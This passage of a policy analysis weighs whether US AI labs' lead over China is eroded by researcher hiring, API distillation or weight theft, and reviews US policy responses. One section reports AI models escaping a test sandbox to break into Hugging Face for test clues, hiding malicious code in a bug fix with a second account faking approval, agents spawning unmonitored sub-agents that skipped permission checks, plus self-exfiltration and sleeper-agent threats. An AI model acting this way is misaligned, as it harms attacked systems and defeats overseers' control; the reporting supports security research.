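Over half of DeepSeek's authors whose careers are known had never studied or worked outside China. Of the internationally mobile authors in the update, 70.3 per cent had ended up in China. The update presents this as a failure of American retention, but the figure cannot show how many researchers the US loses. The sample consists of people who contributed to a Chinese company's models, so it was bound to include many who live in China. A study of retention has to start from people who were in the US.

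The 2025 study also lists the authors' US institutions, which matter more for algorithmic secrets than the totals do. The 49 authors had links to 65 institutions, mostly universities, along with hospitals, non-profits and companies in other industries. Google was the only frontier model developer among them, and no author had a link to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The study lists the one DeepSeek author's Google affiliation as current, so that person probably went to Google after working with DeepSeek.

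A doctorate at Stanford or Carnegie Mellon teaches someone to design experiments and judge results, mostly using published methods. It gives no access to a company's data mixtures or failed training runs. Of the 49 authors, 31 had a US affiliation for only one year, too short for a doctorate, and only nine had one for five years or more. American universities may have made DeepSeek's staff better researchers, but this list gives almost no sign that they knew a US lab's training recipe when they joined.

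Errors in the catalogue can make these numbers too high or too low. OpenAlex builds its author profiles automatically and can merge people who share a name. That may explain why the DeepSeek authors' supposed employers include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas and a fuel cell maker, and why four of the authors appear never to have studied or worked in China. Such mistakes would exaggerate DeepSeek's foreign experience. But a catalogue of publications can also miss the experience of someone who spent two years at OpenAI without putting their name on a paper.

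The 31 people who contributed to all five of the early papers had somewhat more international careers than the rest. Zegart and Johnston found affiliations for 28 of them. Half of the 28 had been abroad at some point, and eight had been in the US, again at universities, such as Boston College, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Michigan. One of the R1 paper's leading authors had also been at Microsoft Research in Britain.

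### Where the field's top researchers work

Broader studies use people who publish at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, as a sample of the world's best AI researchers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, continued a series that the think tank MacroPolo began. It covers 10,280 authors, about 40 per cent of everyone with a paper at the 2025 conference, and treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin.

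According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share of these researchers who work in China rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent.

The study's other numbers suggest an explanation for this other than a mass return from America. In 2022, 46 per cent of the researchers had a Chinese first degree and 57 per cent of those worked in China, so 26 per cent of the whole sample had both studied and worked there. By 2025, 57 per cent had a Chinese first degree and 69 per cent of those worked in China, or 39 per cent of the whole sample. Nearly everyone in the sample who works in China therefore also took their first degree there.

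Roughly half of the 13-point rise came from the growing number of Chinese graduates at the conference, and the other half from a larger share of them working in China. If that share had stayed at 57 per cent, the result for 2025 would have been about 32 per cent. Some of the additional graduates working in China may have returned from the US, but the method cannot identify them. Wu, for example, took his first degree in Nanjing, so if he were in the sample he would be counted in the same way as a colleague who had never left.

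The study's headline ratio has the same limitation. For every 30 researchers from China who work in the US, only one from the US works in China, compared with a ratio of 46 to one in 2022. A move like Yao's from OpenAI to Tencent reduces the number of Chinese researchers in the US by one but doesn't change the number of Americans in China. The ratio does show that China attracts very few Americans. China has made recruiting leading scientists a national priority, but it struggles to attract foreign AI researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). For now, US lab experience reaches China mainly through people who grew up there.

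NeurIPS papers are also a poor guide to frontier experience. Most of what the leading companies know about training large models never appears at a conference, and many NeurIPS authors are students. The institution with the most top researchers changed from Google in 2022 to Peking University by 2025. That could be because research at Peking University improved or because Google's staff published less, and only the first would bring China closer to the frontier.

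### Most Chinese researchers in the US have stayed

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and were then studying or working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

Because the sample is so small, the true share that went to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent. The study also classifies researchers by where their employer is headquartered, so one who moved to a US company's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with an exodus. Sheehan found it "honestly quite surprising" how well the US had kept these researchers, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

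Of the few who left, two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and did research at Google Brain and Meta before starting Moonshot in 2023. His career is the best argument that a single returnee can matter a great deal. But he did that research before anyone had released a reasoning model, so he brought home mostly skill and judgement, and Moonshot had to obtain today's methods some other way.

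The Economist found more movement when it analysed over 4,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. The Business Times reports that, among Chinese researchers who took graduate degrees abroad, the share who had gone home rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. The two studies can both be right because they cover different people. Sheehan and Zhuang followed a group that was already in the US in 2019, while The Economist's figure includes people who studied in other countries or graduated recently, when China had more good jobs to offer. People who go home straight after a doctorate have had little chance to learn a frontier lab's secrets.

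American labs still depend heavily on researchers from China. About half the staff of Meta's superintelligence lab are Chinese, and about 15 per cent of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-5 hold Chinese degrees, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. People also move from Chinese developers to American ones. Meta recently recruited AI engineers from Alibaba, according to VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample, the US had a net gain of 2,145 researchers from migration, and China had a net loss of 1,729.

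The headhunters' 30 moves are few compared with the number of people who could leave. In 2022, 38 per cent of the top researchers at US institutions had first degrees from Chinese universities, and the Carnegie study found that this share had since risen by four percentage points. If it is now about 42 per cent, roughly 3,700 NeurIPS 2025 authors were graduates of Chinese universities working in the US. Thirty people would be less than 1 per cent of them.

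Better pay could draw more researchers to China. The headhunters said that Chinese companies' offers can be worth more than Silicon Valley's after tax and living costs. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, considers Chinese pay fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Young researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn much more than those in China, but this need not contradict the other accounts, because the biggest Chinese offers go to senior people, who also know the most secrets.

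### How much does China need them?

The main rival explanation for China's progress is that it trains enough good researchers of its own. The DeepSeek study supports this, and so does the number of graduates. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nine of the ten universities that educated the most NeurIPS 2025 authors as undergraduates are Chinese. Tsinghua accounts for about 4 per cent of all authors, four times as many as MIT, the only American university in the ten.

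Fewer of these graduates now leave. A careers official at Tsinghua told the Financial Times that about 20 per cent of its engineering graduates apply for doctorates in the US, down from about 50 per cent before the pandemic. The reasons include stricter American immigration policy and better opportunities at home.

The timing also supports this explanation. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Wu joined ByteDance and before most of the moves that the headhunters counted. Chinese models had already been trailing American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, so recruits from US frontier labs can hardly have been the main cause of the catch-up. The lag has not clearly shrunk since they arrived, although hiring could take longer to have an effect and other changes might have hidden it.

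Experienced recruits still have value, even with a large supply of well-trained graduates. Few of those graduates are likely to have managed a training run on the scale that Google can afford, and a capable team can make good use of what someone like Zhou remembers of one. Dai Mingjie, a policy researcher at South China University of Technology, told The Business Times that the movement of people between countries has shortened the learning curve of China's technology industry.

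DeepSeek may also be unusual. Moonshot's founder trained in the US, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba evidently thought that experience at a US lab was worth paying for. No one has done a comparable study of the staff at those four companies. Such a study could well find more people who had worked at a frontier lab than Hoover found at DeepSeek.

There is therefore little evidence so far that people who moved to Chinese employers took much of the recipe with them. Even a complete recipe would probably save a new employer only a few months, and most recruits know only part of one. A few senior hires might save ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba a month or two each in the areas they know best, though this is a guess. The benefit to China as a whole would be smaller unless the knowledge spread to the developers with the strongest models.

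The supply of future returnees may also shrink, because the Chinese graduates who now skip an American doctorate are less likely to reach a US lab and gain experience they could bring back. But the thousands of Chinese researchers already in the US could still make many more moves like Zhou's if enough decided to go home.

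## What does protecting the weights still prevent?

Distillation and hiring can both help a Chinese developer build a better model, but neither provides a copy of an American one. Stealing the weights does, and the stolen model may be one that no customer has used. The table compares the three routes from the developer's point of view.

| | Stealing the weights | API distillation | Hiring researchers |
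|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | The model itself | Answers and grades for training its own model | Methods, judgement and knowledge of failures |
| How soon it helps | Perhaps weeks after the theft | Usually several months after the model's release | After months of experiments and training |
| How complete it is | Every skill the model has, but no recipe for the next one | Strongest in the skills the distiller asked about | Usually one part of the recipe |
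| Computing power still needed | Enough to run the model | Enough to train a student, including reinforcement learning | Enough for experiments and a full training run |
| Would the owner notice? | Possibly not | Often, though relays hide who is asking | It sees the departure, but not what the person reveals |
| Does it reach unreleased models? | Yes | Only if someone gets hold of an account or key with access | It reaches the methods, but not the model |

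Distilling a model gives its owner more chances to notice than stealing its weights does, because a distiller must collect many transcripts, while a thief needs to copy one file only once and leaves the original in place. Anthropic counts distillation as successful only if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the student model on high-risk agent tests, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

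A thief would still get more out of the file with help from a recruit who knew how the developer had trained the model.

### What the file gives that answers do not

A student model usually performs worse than its teacher, as the ones DeepSeek distilled from R1 did. A stolen copy matches the original because it does the same calculations with the same numbers. The thief also skips the months of collecting answers and training, and only has to get the model running. An experienced team might do that in a few weeks, but this is a guess, because leading models may depend on custom software to run efficiently.

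A thief can see the stolen model's probability for every token, which a text-only API withholds. That makes full on-policy distillation possible, in which the stolen model scores the student model's own attempts. The thief can continue for as long as chips are available, because no provider can close the account. Generating as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1 would cost about $20,000 at half a cent per thousand tokens, which RAND gave as an upper figure in 2024.

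The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that Chinese developers could steal a large model and distil it into smaller, cheaper ones, which would let them get round the controls on chips. It calls this approach "take and transfer". The smaller models would lose some of the original's breadth, as distilled models generally do, but would be much easier to run at scale.

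A stolen model also writes out its reasoning in full, but outsiders have found ways to extract hidden reasoning without stealing the weights. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported one that involved OpenAI's compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue working. The security company Xint said a flaw in compaction had let researchers move reasoning traces between models. A provider can fix a flaw like that, but it can't change a stolen model running on a thief's computers.

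The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public and offers Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation, but the two have identical weights. The main difference is that Fable 5 runs behind classifiers that block more kinds of request. Anthropic judges its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Someone who stole the weights would not have to break the classifiers, because they are separate programs and the model can run without them. The model's tendency to refuse is part of the weights, but the thief can train it away.

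Selling API access to Fable 5 therefore exposes much less than losing its weights would. Zhipu reportedly gave up distilling Fable because the cyber safeguards got in the way, and those safeguards would not have hindered someone who had stolen the weights.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation, too, can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures, since a distiller has no reason to train the student on refusals. However, distillation works best for skills that the teacher's outputs demonstrate. If the teacher refuses to write working attacks, the distiller has to develop that skill in the student some other way, such as through reinforcement learning.

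### Models that customers cannot query

In 2026 US developers kept several of their strongest models from the public for weeks or months. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April to a small group of organisations for defence against cyberattacks. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* describes how OpenAI and Google also gave cybersecurity models to selected users first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's staff had access to the model by 24 February, but the public got no model of that class until Fable 5 in June, about three and a half months later.

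These delays make the lead over China larger than public comparisons suggest. In June, users praised Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for matching Claude Opus 4.8 on agent tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). At the time, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release the stronger Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Some models never go on sale. In August, Anthropic disclosed a model it calls "Model 2", which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. OpenAI was then slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A month earlier, OpenAI had tested the cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside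 a more capable unreleased model, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

It is hard to say how many months ahead such models are. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index puts Model 2 only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is probably too low, because Anthropic may not have given an internal model the general skills that the index measures. A thief interested in AI research would care more about a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3.

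If Anthropic trains its products on data that Model 2 generates, distillers may get some of Model 2's ability indirectly from the products' answers, but only after the products go on sale.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't fully protect it from unauthorised queries. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview, which they could query for roughly two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and the contractors did not reach the weights. They could keep any answers they had collected, but without the weights they could not keep using the model.

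### How many months is hardening worth?

The sceptic's claim that hardening barely changes the US–China gap depends on how many months of lead it preserves on average. With the symbols changed slightly, the earlier formula for this is:

benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × (G₀ − G₁)

Here p₀ is the chance that China steals the best US model within a year under present security, and p₁ is the chance after hardening. G₀ is the capability lag without a theft, and G₁ is the lag after one. Both lags should include unreleased US models, since a thief can take those too.

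Suppose that hardening lowers the chance of theft from 30 to 10 per cent. Chinese models trail public US ones by seven months, the Epoch AI average since 2023, and internal US models lead the public ones by another four. Without a theft, the lag is 11 months. If a theft gives China the best internal model, the lag falls to zero for the moment, and the benefit is:

(0.3 − 0.1) × (11 − 0) = 2.2 months

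These inputs are illustrative. The four-month internal lead is close to the delay for Mythos Preview but well above the one-month estimate for Model 2. With a one-month lead, the benefit would be 1.6 months. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can estimate the two probabilities well, and people inside them may not be able to either.

The average also combines uneven outcomes. Hardening would save the whole 11-month lead in one year out of five, and in the other four it would make no difference to whether a theft happened.

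The seven-month lag already includes whatever Chinese developers gain from distillation. If the lag would be five months longer without distillation, G₀ would be 16 months and hardening would be worth 0.2 × 16, or 3.2 months. In that case, distillation lowers the value of hardening by about a third. If distillation saves Chinese developers only two months, the reduction is about 15 per cent. Hiring also lowers the value of hardening, though probably by less. Distillation and hiring would make hardening nearly worthless only if they closed nearly all of the gap, and the measured lag shows that they have not.

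The formula also suggests that a provider has more reason to protect its weights after it stops distillation. The provider would then lose a larger lead if the weights were stolen, and others would have more incentive to steal them. Anthropic expects that incentive to rise as it verifies customers more strictly and blocks distillers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If ending distillation raised the chance of theft under present security from 30 to 40 per cent, and hardening could still lower it to 10, the benefit of hardening would be 0.3 × 16, or 4.8 months.

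A single theft loses its value as the frontier moves. Suppose a thief copies the best US model once, and both countries' own developers continue at the same pace. Six months later, the copy is six months behind the newest US model, while China's own best model is still 11 months behind, so the copy puts China five months ahead of where it would otherwise be. After 11 months, the copy gives China no advantage. Averaged over the first year, the theft shortens the US lead by about five months, and the benefit of hardening falls from 2.2 months to one.

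This calculation assumes that the thief only uses the copy. An attacker who remains inside the developer's network can steal each new model, which would keep the lag near zero. A stolen model that is good at AI research could also help build its own successor, so part of the gain would last after the copy was out of date. The Cipher Brief mentions this risk for internal models that automate research or produce training data, and Anthropic uses Model 2 for both.

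### When would the bypass claim hold?

The sceptic is right wherever the benefit is close to zero. The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Fall in the chance of theft | Lead lost to a theft, in months | Benefit, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 11 | 2.2 |
| Chinese models trail by two months, and internal models lead by one | 20 points | 3 | 0.6 |
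| The thief has too few chips to use more than half the advantage | 20 points | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| US developers release every model at once | 20 points | 7 | 1.4 |
| Hardening stops very few state attacks | 2 points | 11 | 0.2 |

A very short lag between open-weight and closed models would support the sceptic, but most estimates are too long to do so. The lowest recent average comes from Epoch AI, which found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026. With a one-month internal lead, that lag gives a benefit of one month.

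The lag could also grow. Anthropic has argued that the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and closed the loopholes in export controls. With the same probabilities, hardening would then be worth 2.4 to 4.8 months, even without counting unreleased models separately. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies, and its range is more a hope than a forecast. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates a much larger difference, with smuggled chips and stolen technology keeping China one or two years behind instead of four or five. That estimate combines several kinds of help, so it doesn't show the value of stolen weights alone.

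**A shortage of chips** limits what a thief can do with stolen weights, but probably doesn't make them useless. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that Chinese companies pay around 60 per cent more for it than they would without sanctions. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights of a four-terabyte model would take at least 29 of them.

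Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, each with 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. The weights of the four-terabyte model would fit in the same luggage. If each server held eight H200s, the 300 servers could run about 80 copies of the model, or somewhat fewer because each copy also needs working memory.

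Eighty copies might be enough for a hacking unit or a research group, but they would not be enough to serve hundreds of millions of customers. They also might not speed up AI research much if the US developer were running thousands. As Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out, companies that can run more of the best models could use them to pull further ahead in research. A lack of chips therefore reduces the value of a stolen model most for uses that need many copies.

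Who holds the copy also matters. An intelligence service that stole a model might not share it with Moonshot or Alibaba. Anthropic has warned that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's military and security services. A secretly stolen model would raise the same concern. The published lag would then stay the same, even though the Chinese state would have closed the gap for its own use.

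**Releasing strong models quickly** would remove the internal lead, but a thief would still save the time needed to build an equivalent. In the example, the thief's benefit falls only from 2.2 months to 1.4. Quick release would also have to include the abilities that classifiers now block, and US developers moved in the opposite direction in 2026 with Mythos, Astra and Model 2.

**Hardening that fails against a state** is the condition closest to the present. According to Anthropic's February risk report, the company's protection for its more dangerous models covers most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

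Anthropic lists ten controls, including a second employee's approval for access to the weights, a ban on unapproved software on staff computers, and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The transfer limits help but aren't decisive. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a four-terabyte file in about 11 hours. At one megabyte a second it would take 46 days, which gives defenders more time to notice. But a capable state can wait 46 days, and it could also try to switch off the limit or recruit someone with access.

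If better security of this kind only lowered China's chance of success from 30 to 28 per cent, it would preserve about a week of lead. The sceptic would then be right that it barely affects the gap, but because the protection was too weak for the attacker. The effect would be just as small if nobody had ever distilled a model or changed jobs. Protection built to withstand leading states would preserve more of the lead, if anyone can build it.

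### Reasons that do not depend on the gap

Even if China were level with the US, a developer would still have reasons to protect its weights. Criminals could use a stolen model for fraud or hacking without any safeguards. They are much easier to stop than a state, and the controls Anthropic lists are designed to stop them.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models without safeguards and with internet access. In ten of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious incident, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make the change look approved. A criminal who stole the weights could deliberately request attacks like this one.

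Stealing a model's weights might not give criminals a lasting advantage, because an open-weight model they can download several months later will probably be about as good. But those months can be useful to defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first so that they could strengthen their systems before attackers had similar tools, and a stolen copy would take away that head start.

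Other states might also want the weights. A country without a leading AI developer would gain little from hiring one American researcher or buying millions of answers, since it has no strong model of its own to improve. It could run a stolen model with a modest number of chips, but it could also run the best open-weight model, so it would gain from theft only to the extent that the stolen model is better.

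Someone who can access the weights may also be able to alter them. The Cipher Brief points to experiments with "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally in tests but misbehave later under particular conditions. An attacker who built this behavior into a model used by the US military or a power company could do great harm without copying anything. Restricting who can write to weight storage, and checking that the files have not changed, would make such an attack harder.

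A model could also steal its own weights. Anthropic's list of risks from AI systems includes "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies its weights to computers outside the developer's control and runs there. In February, Anthropic judged that it had seen no incident that could conceivably be related to a model pursuing a seriously misaligned goal.

Several incidents since then have shown that models can escape containment. In July, the two OpenAI models under test exploited a vulnerability to get out of their sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and broke into the AI library Hugging Face. Conger reports that they had inferred it might hold clues about how to pass the test. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a misconfigured test environment.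 None of these models is known to have tried to copy its own weights, but they showed the hacking skills that such an attempt would require.

Some of the controls that slow down human thieves would also slow down a model trying to steal weights. A limit on outgoing data works whoever starts the transfer, and a second person's approval is hard for a program to fake. But a model that does a company's engineering work may already have an employee's permissions, which makes it more like the sophisticated insider that Anthropic's protection does not cover.

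Monitoring can miss such a model. In one case from Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and automated monitoring covered none of them. Anthropic found out only because one deleted a large number of jobs. It thinks this was a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

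Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. He notes that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, which Anthropic discovered only in a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI. Anthropic thinks its current models are unlikely to succeed in escaping, partly because it expects to catch the attempt.

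## What can governments do about distillation and mobility?

By early December 2026, the US government had repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distillation and threatened to punish them, but its measures against distillation were mostly warnings and voluntary cooperation. It has even fewer tools for stopping researchers from moving, and some of those tools could drive more researchers to China.

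### What Washington has done so far

The main policy document is NSTM-4, a memorandum that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent to federal agencies on 23 April. As Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains, Kratsios committed the administration to telling US AI companies who is trying to distil their models and how, and helping them coordinate their defences. On penalties, he promised only to "explore a range of measures".

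The other measures are at different stages.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it does or would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | 23 April | Shares intelligence and good practice with companies | Policy statement without penalties |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | 22 April (committee vote) | Names distillers and allows sanctions | Not law |
| NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum | June | Has officials develop protections for frontier models with willing companies | Voluntary for companies |
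| Treasury's warning of sanctions | 22 July | Threatens Chinese companies with sanctions and export restrictions | Still the stated position in mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | 22 October (introduced) | Has a standards agency define distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards | In a House committee |

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is the most ambitious of these. It would work in four steps:

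1. Within 180 days, the government identifies the organisations that have carried out extraction attacks on US models, and those that supply the fraudulent accounts.
2. It publishes a list of the attackers and reports to Congress, with annual updates for three years.
3. Officials vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.
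4. The president may freeze the property of those on the list, but does not have to.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three China bills to the defence bill, all concerning chips, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If the distillation bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

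Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the clearest threat in July, when he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). On 17 November, Reuters asked the Commerce Department about its policy, and the department referred it to earlier statements like this one, The Straits Times reports.

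Talks with China have achieved little on distillation. In April the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about it and sent Beijing a formal message. Commerce officials raised it again in Chengdu in July but got no concrete commitment. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the AI agreement Bessent highlighted was to keep humans involved in military decisions (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China has also begun to argue that banning distillation would itself be an unfair trade practice, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

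### Would penalties change anyone's behaviour?

A distillation campaign may cost a few million dollars, and so far the worst consequence has usually been losing some accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* therefore proposes penalties that increase in stages. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It would then stop US cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and sanction the relay operators and individual engineers involved. If that failed, it would freeze the developers' assets and cut off their dealings with Americans. At each stage, the developers could reduce the pressure by ending their distillation.

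Zhipu's case suggests that the first stage would do little by itself. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic still accuses it of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026, and its models have stayed about as close to the US frontier as Chinese models usually are. Listing can make chips harder to get, but it hardly affects access to Claude, which Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese companies. Some companies have also set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. The US had a rule to cover such subsidiaries, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

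Harsher sanctions would affect Americans too. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and freezing Moonshot's assets would create uncertainty for products like that. China could retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that US manufacturers need, as it has done before.

Sanctions also cannot remove what a developer has already learned. If one company distils Claude and publishes its own model's weights, others can learn from that model without using an American API.

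### Why the legal case is weak

A distiller who violates OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms breaches a contract. The provider can close the account or sue, but suing means working out who was behind a false name and then enforcing a judgment against a company in China. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviews the other laws a provider might use and finds that most are poorly suited to distillation.

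Copyright protects work by human authors. A model's answer qualifies only if a person contributed enough of the creative work, and that person is more likely to be the customer than the provider. Copyright might protect the model's software, but distillation does not copy it. Distillation also does not by itself use a patented method.

Trade-secret law is hard to use for a different reason. A provider can hardly claim that answers it sells to anyone with an account are secret. The nearest precedent Sokhansanj finds is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a US appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from a public website. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code. He acknowledges that the argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. In September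 Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of obtaining it. If Anthropic can prove this, it has a better trade-secret claim over the reasoning than over the answers.

The most promising law is probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may access information does not break this law just by using it for an improper purpose. An ordinary customer who trains a model on Claude's answers therefore probably does not break it. But a distiller who returns under a false identity after a ban may, because evading a block on access is closer to what the statute forbids. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Prosecutors would still struggle to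 bring defendants from China to an American court.

Congress could close these gaps by criminalising intentional distillation that violates a provider's terms, as Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggested in 2025. But private companies write those terms and can change them, so such a law would let a company decide which of its competitors' research was a crime.

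### Can competitors share what they know?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation in April through the Frontier Model Forum. One company might share a payment card number or network address that it has linked to a group of fraudulent accounts, so the others can search their own records for it.

These companies are also rivals, so antitrust law restricts what they can agree to. If they jointly refused to serve a customer, it could look like a boycott. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the rules was limiting what the companies shared. Just Security's analysis argues that a court would probably accept a narrow exchange of security information after weighing its benefits against any harm to competition, but that company lawyers will be cautious if they have to judge each case separately.

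In 2014 the US antitrust authorities announced that legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information should not raise antitrust problems, and Congress put a similar protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute has asked the authorities for a similar statement about sharing information on distillation. This looks like one of the easier steps available, and even Sokhansanj supports a targeted exemption. Such a statement would help most against distillers who switch providers after a ban.

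### Do chip controls matter more?

Distillation weakens US restrictions on selling chips to China, because a developer that can learn from an American model needs less computing power of its own. But distillation also requires chips, particularly for the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic concludes that distillation strengthens the case for the restrictions. Nathan Lambert is much less worried about it but also favours limiting chips, which he thinks would do more than any attempt to block distillation.

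The earlier formula for converting computing power into time can compare the two policies. If r is the US advantage in compute, and k and g are again the multiplier from distillation and the yearly growth in effective compute, the lag in years is:

lag = ln(r ÷ k) ÷ ln g

With g at 15, the lag in months is as follows.

| US advantage in compute | No distillation | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 4 |
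|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 12.3 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| 32 times | 15.4 | 12.3 | 9.2 |

Halving China's compute adds about three months to the lag in every column, so chip controls remain useful despite distillation. Ending distillation entirely would add three months if its multiplier is 2 and six months if it is 4. Lambert's comparison is therefore plausible if distillation saves little compute, or if governments can enforce chip limits better than they can stop distillation. The formula may also understate the value of chip controls, because a developer with fewer chips gets less out of the answers it buys.

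US chip policy has been inconsistent in 2026. In January the administration began considering, case by case, applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Alibaba was approved to buy 75,000. If all 75,000 were H200s running at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, they could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, almost 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for training R1.

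Not all these approvals led to sales. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, and Nvidia has stopped shipping them to China. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that on 16 November the administration also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, which Bessent had sought for months. Bessent considers the limits on older chips sufficient. Congress may go further, since the three bills attached to the defence package would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and help the government track where chips go.

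### The case for restraint

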